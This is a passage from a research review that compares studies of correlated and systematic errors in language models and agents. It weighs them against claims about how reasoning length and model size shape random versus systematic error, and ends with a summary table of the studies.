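Accuracy alone could produce the same pattern. The score counts changes between right and wrong answers as well as changes from one wrong answer to another, and answers switch between right and wrong most often when accuracy is near 50%. The passage moved the reasoning models' accuracy towards 50%, so their answers should vary more, and moved the accuracy of the models with no reasoning mode further below 50%, so theirs should vary less. The middle group also fits, since its accuracy ended up slightly further from 50% than it began. This argument uses average accuracy, which hides large differences between problems.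 Computing the collision index on the same answers would show whether wrong answers repeat more in one group than in another.

The experiment therefore doesn't contradict Althoubi. It also doesn't test reasoning length, because the models ran in their default modes and the analysis doesn't compare long runs with short ones.

### Errors shared between models

Different models often give the same wrong answer too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often this happens on questions with three wrong options. If two models chose at random among those options, they would agree a third of the time when both are wrong. Real pairs agreed substantially more often, up to 97% for two closely related Llama models. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong.

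*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Such shared errors make voting between models less effective. A majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%, but a vote can't identify which one.

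Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same problem with numerical estimates. The errors of two answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.91 if the answers came from the same model and 0.59 if from different models. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams made from one of those models, a larger reduction than extra runs achieved. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team made from the best model alone.

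By contrast, Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. That figure includes questions that the much larger Llama model answered correctly, while the 87% for Colombian law covers only models that failed. A model from another company can therefore be a useful check if it answers more questions correctly, but when both models are wrong, they may well give the same wrong answer.

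*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions, six of which all four got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it from run to run, but the sample was too small to show that the overlap was greater than chance. As Althoubi notes, the study also found that some agreement came from the position of the options rather than their content. Shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. A model can therefore make a systematic error because it favours a position, such as option C, without having a false belief about the subject.

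*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more detailed method, with five runs per model on GPQA Diamond. It pairs each run of one model with each run of another and counts how often both give the same wrong answer. Unlike a comparison of single runs, this includes mistakes that a model makes only some of the time.

Agents share errors as well. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested fast decision models, which choose an agent's next action from a list without writing out any reasoning. They gave the models 19,663 situations from household simulations, customer service and other tasks, and asked for both the next action and facts about the situation, such as what the agent was carrying. On 141 situations, all 14 of the more capable fast models answered every factual question correctly and still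 chose a wrong action. If the models' mistakes had been independent, the expected number of such situations would have been zero.

Reasoning helped with some of these 141 situations but not most. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 40% of them, compared with 88% of all the situations. But in one household simulation, GPT-6.1 sometimes answered every factual question correctly and then chose an action that was marked wrong. In 34% of those cases, its action was as good as the one in the answer key. A flawed key can therefore make good models look as if they share an error.

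When models from several companies make the same mistake, the cause is more likely to be a common misconception in their training data or a badly written question than an unintended goal in one of them.

### Newer models and direct replications

The closest test of reasoning length on models from late 2026 measures how consistent their probability judgments are. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records, such as a news source's past accuracy, and asked for the probability of a claim. In separate calls, each model also gave the probabilities needed to calculate the same figure indirectly, such as how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was to be true if the source was careful or careless. For a consistent model, the gap between the direct and calculated figures is zero.

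Some questions came in three wordings, so Potash could separate gaps that persisted from gaps that changed with the wording. If the target is a gap of zero, the persistent part is systematic and the changing part is random. The reported figures imply a random share of about 0.55 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and between 0.76 and 1 for the other six models, which included GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. These estimates are imprecise, and they measure inconsistency rather than error against the truth.

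Longer reasoning was not clearly correlated with larger gaps between a model's answers to different wordings of the same question. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and none was clearly different from zero. If longer runs gave more scattered answers, their gaps should have been larger on average. This counts against extending the median-split result to every kind of task, though each question had only three wordings and many of the problems were simple calculations. DeepSeek V4-Pro reasoned the longest of the models, at 16,900 tokens per answer, but had the lowest random share.

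As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the original experiments. Graham and colleagues tested the original code, but on invented votes. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues, without a new test, that the main experiment on reasoning length doesn't settle the paper's conclusion.

The table compares the closest studies with the claims that the random share of error rises with reasoning length and number of actions, and that its change with model size depends on task difficulty.

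| Study | What it measured | Models | Result for the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Althoubi | How often two wrong answers match, with reasoning on and off | Qwen3, Olmo 3, Gemma 3 | Length: qualifies, since reasoning makes wrong answers repeat more. Size: no clear trend on hard questions |
| Shen and Yao | Concentration of wrong answers where a vote over 20 runs failed | Several sizes, with and without a focus on reasoning | Length: qualifies. Size: qualifies, since larger models repeat errors more |
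| Ghosal and colleagues | Variety of answers after forced extra reasoning | Three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1 output | Length: partly supports, but only well past the normal stopping point |
| Potash | Persistent and changing gaps in probability judgments | Seven models from late 2026 | Length: qualifies, with no link found within a question |
| Akimitsu | Changes of answer over five runs, with a misleading passage | 38 models | Length: not tested directly, and accuracy could explain the result |
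| Tan and colleagues | Errors identical in all samples | Qwen2.5, Llama 3 | Size: supports the fall on easy questions, but repeated errors did not decline |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Shared and random error in numerical estimates | 15 open models, thinking off | Length and size: not tested. Confirms the theory of averaging, with very little random error to remove |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Success over ten runs on 500 coding tasks | Three open models | Actions: not tested, but at least 80% of pass-or-fail error was systematic |
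| Li and colleagues | Wrong actions shared between models | 14 fast decision models, GPT-6.1 | Actions: not tested, since it scores single decisions |
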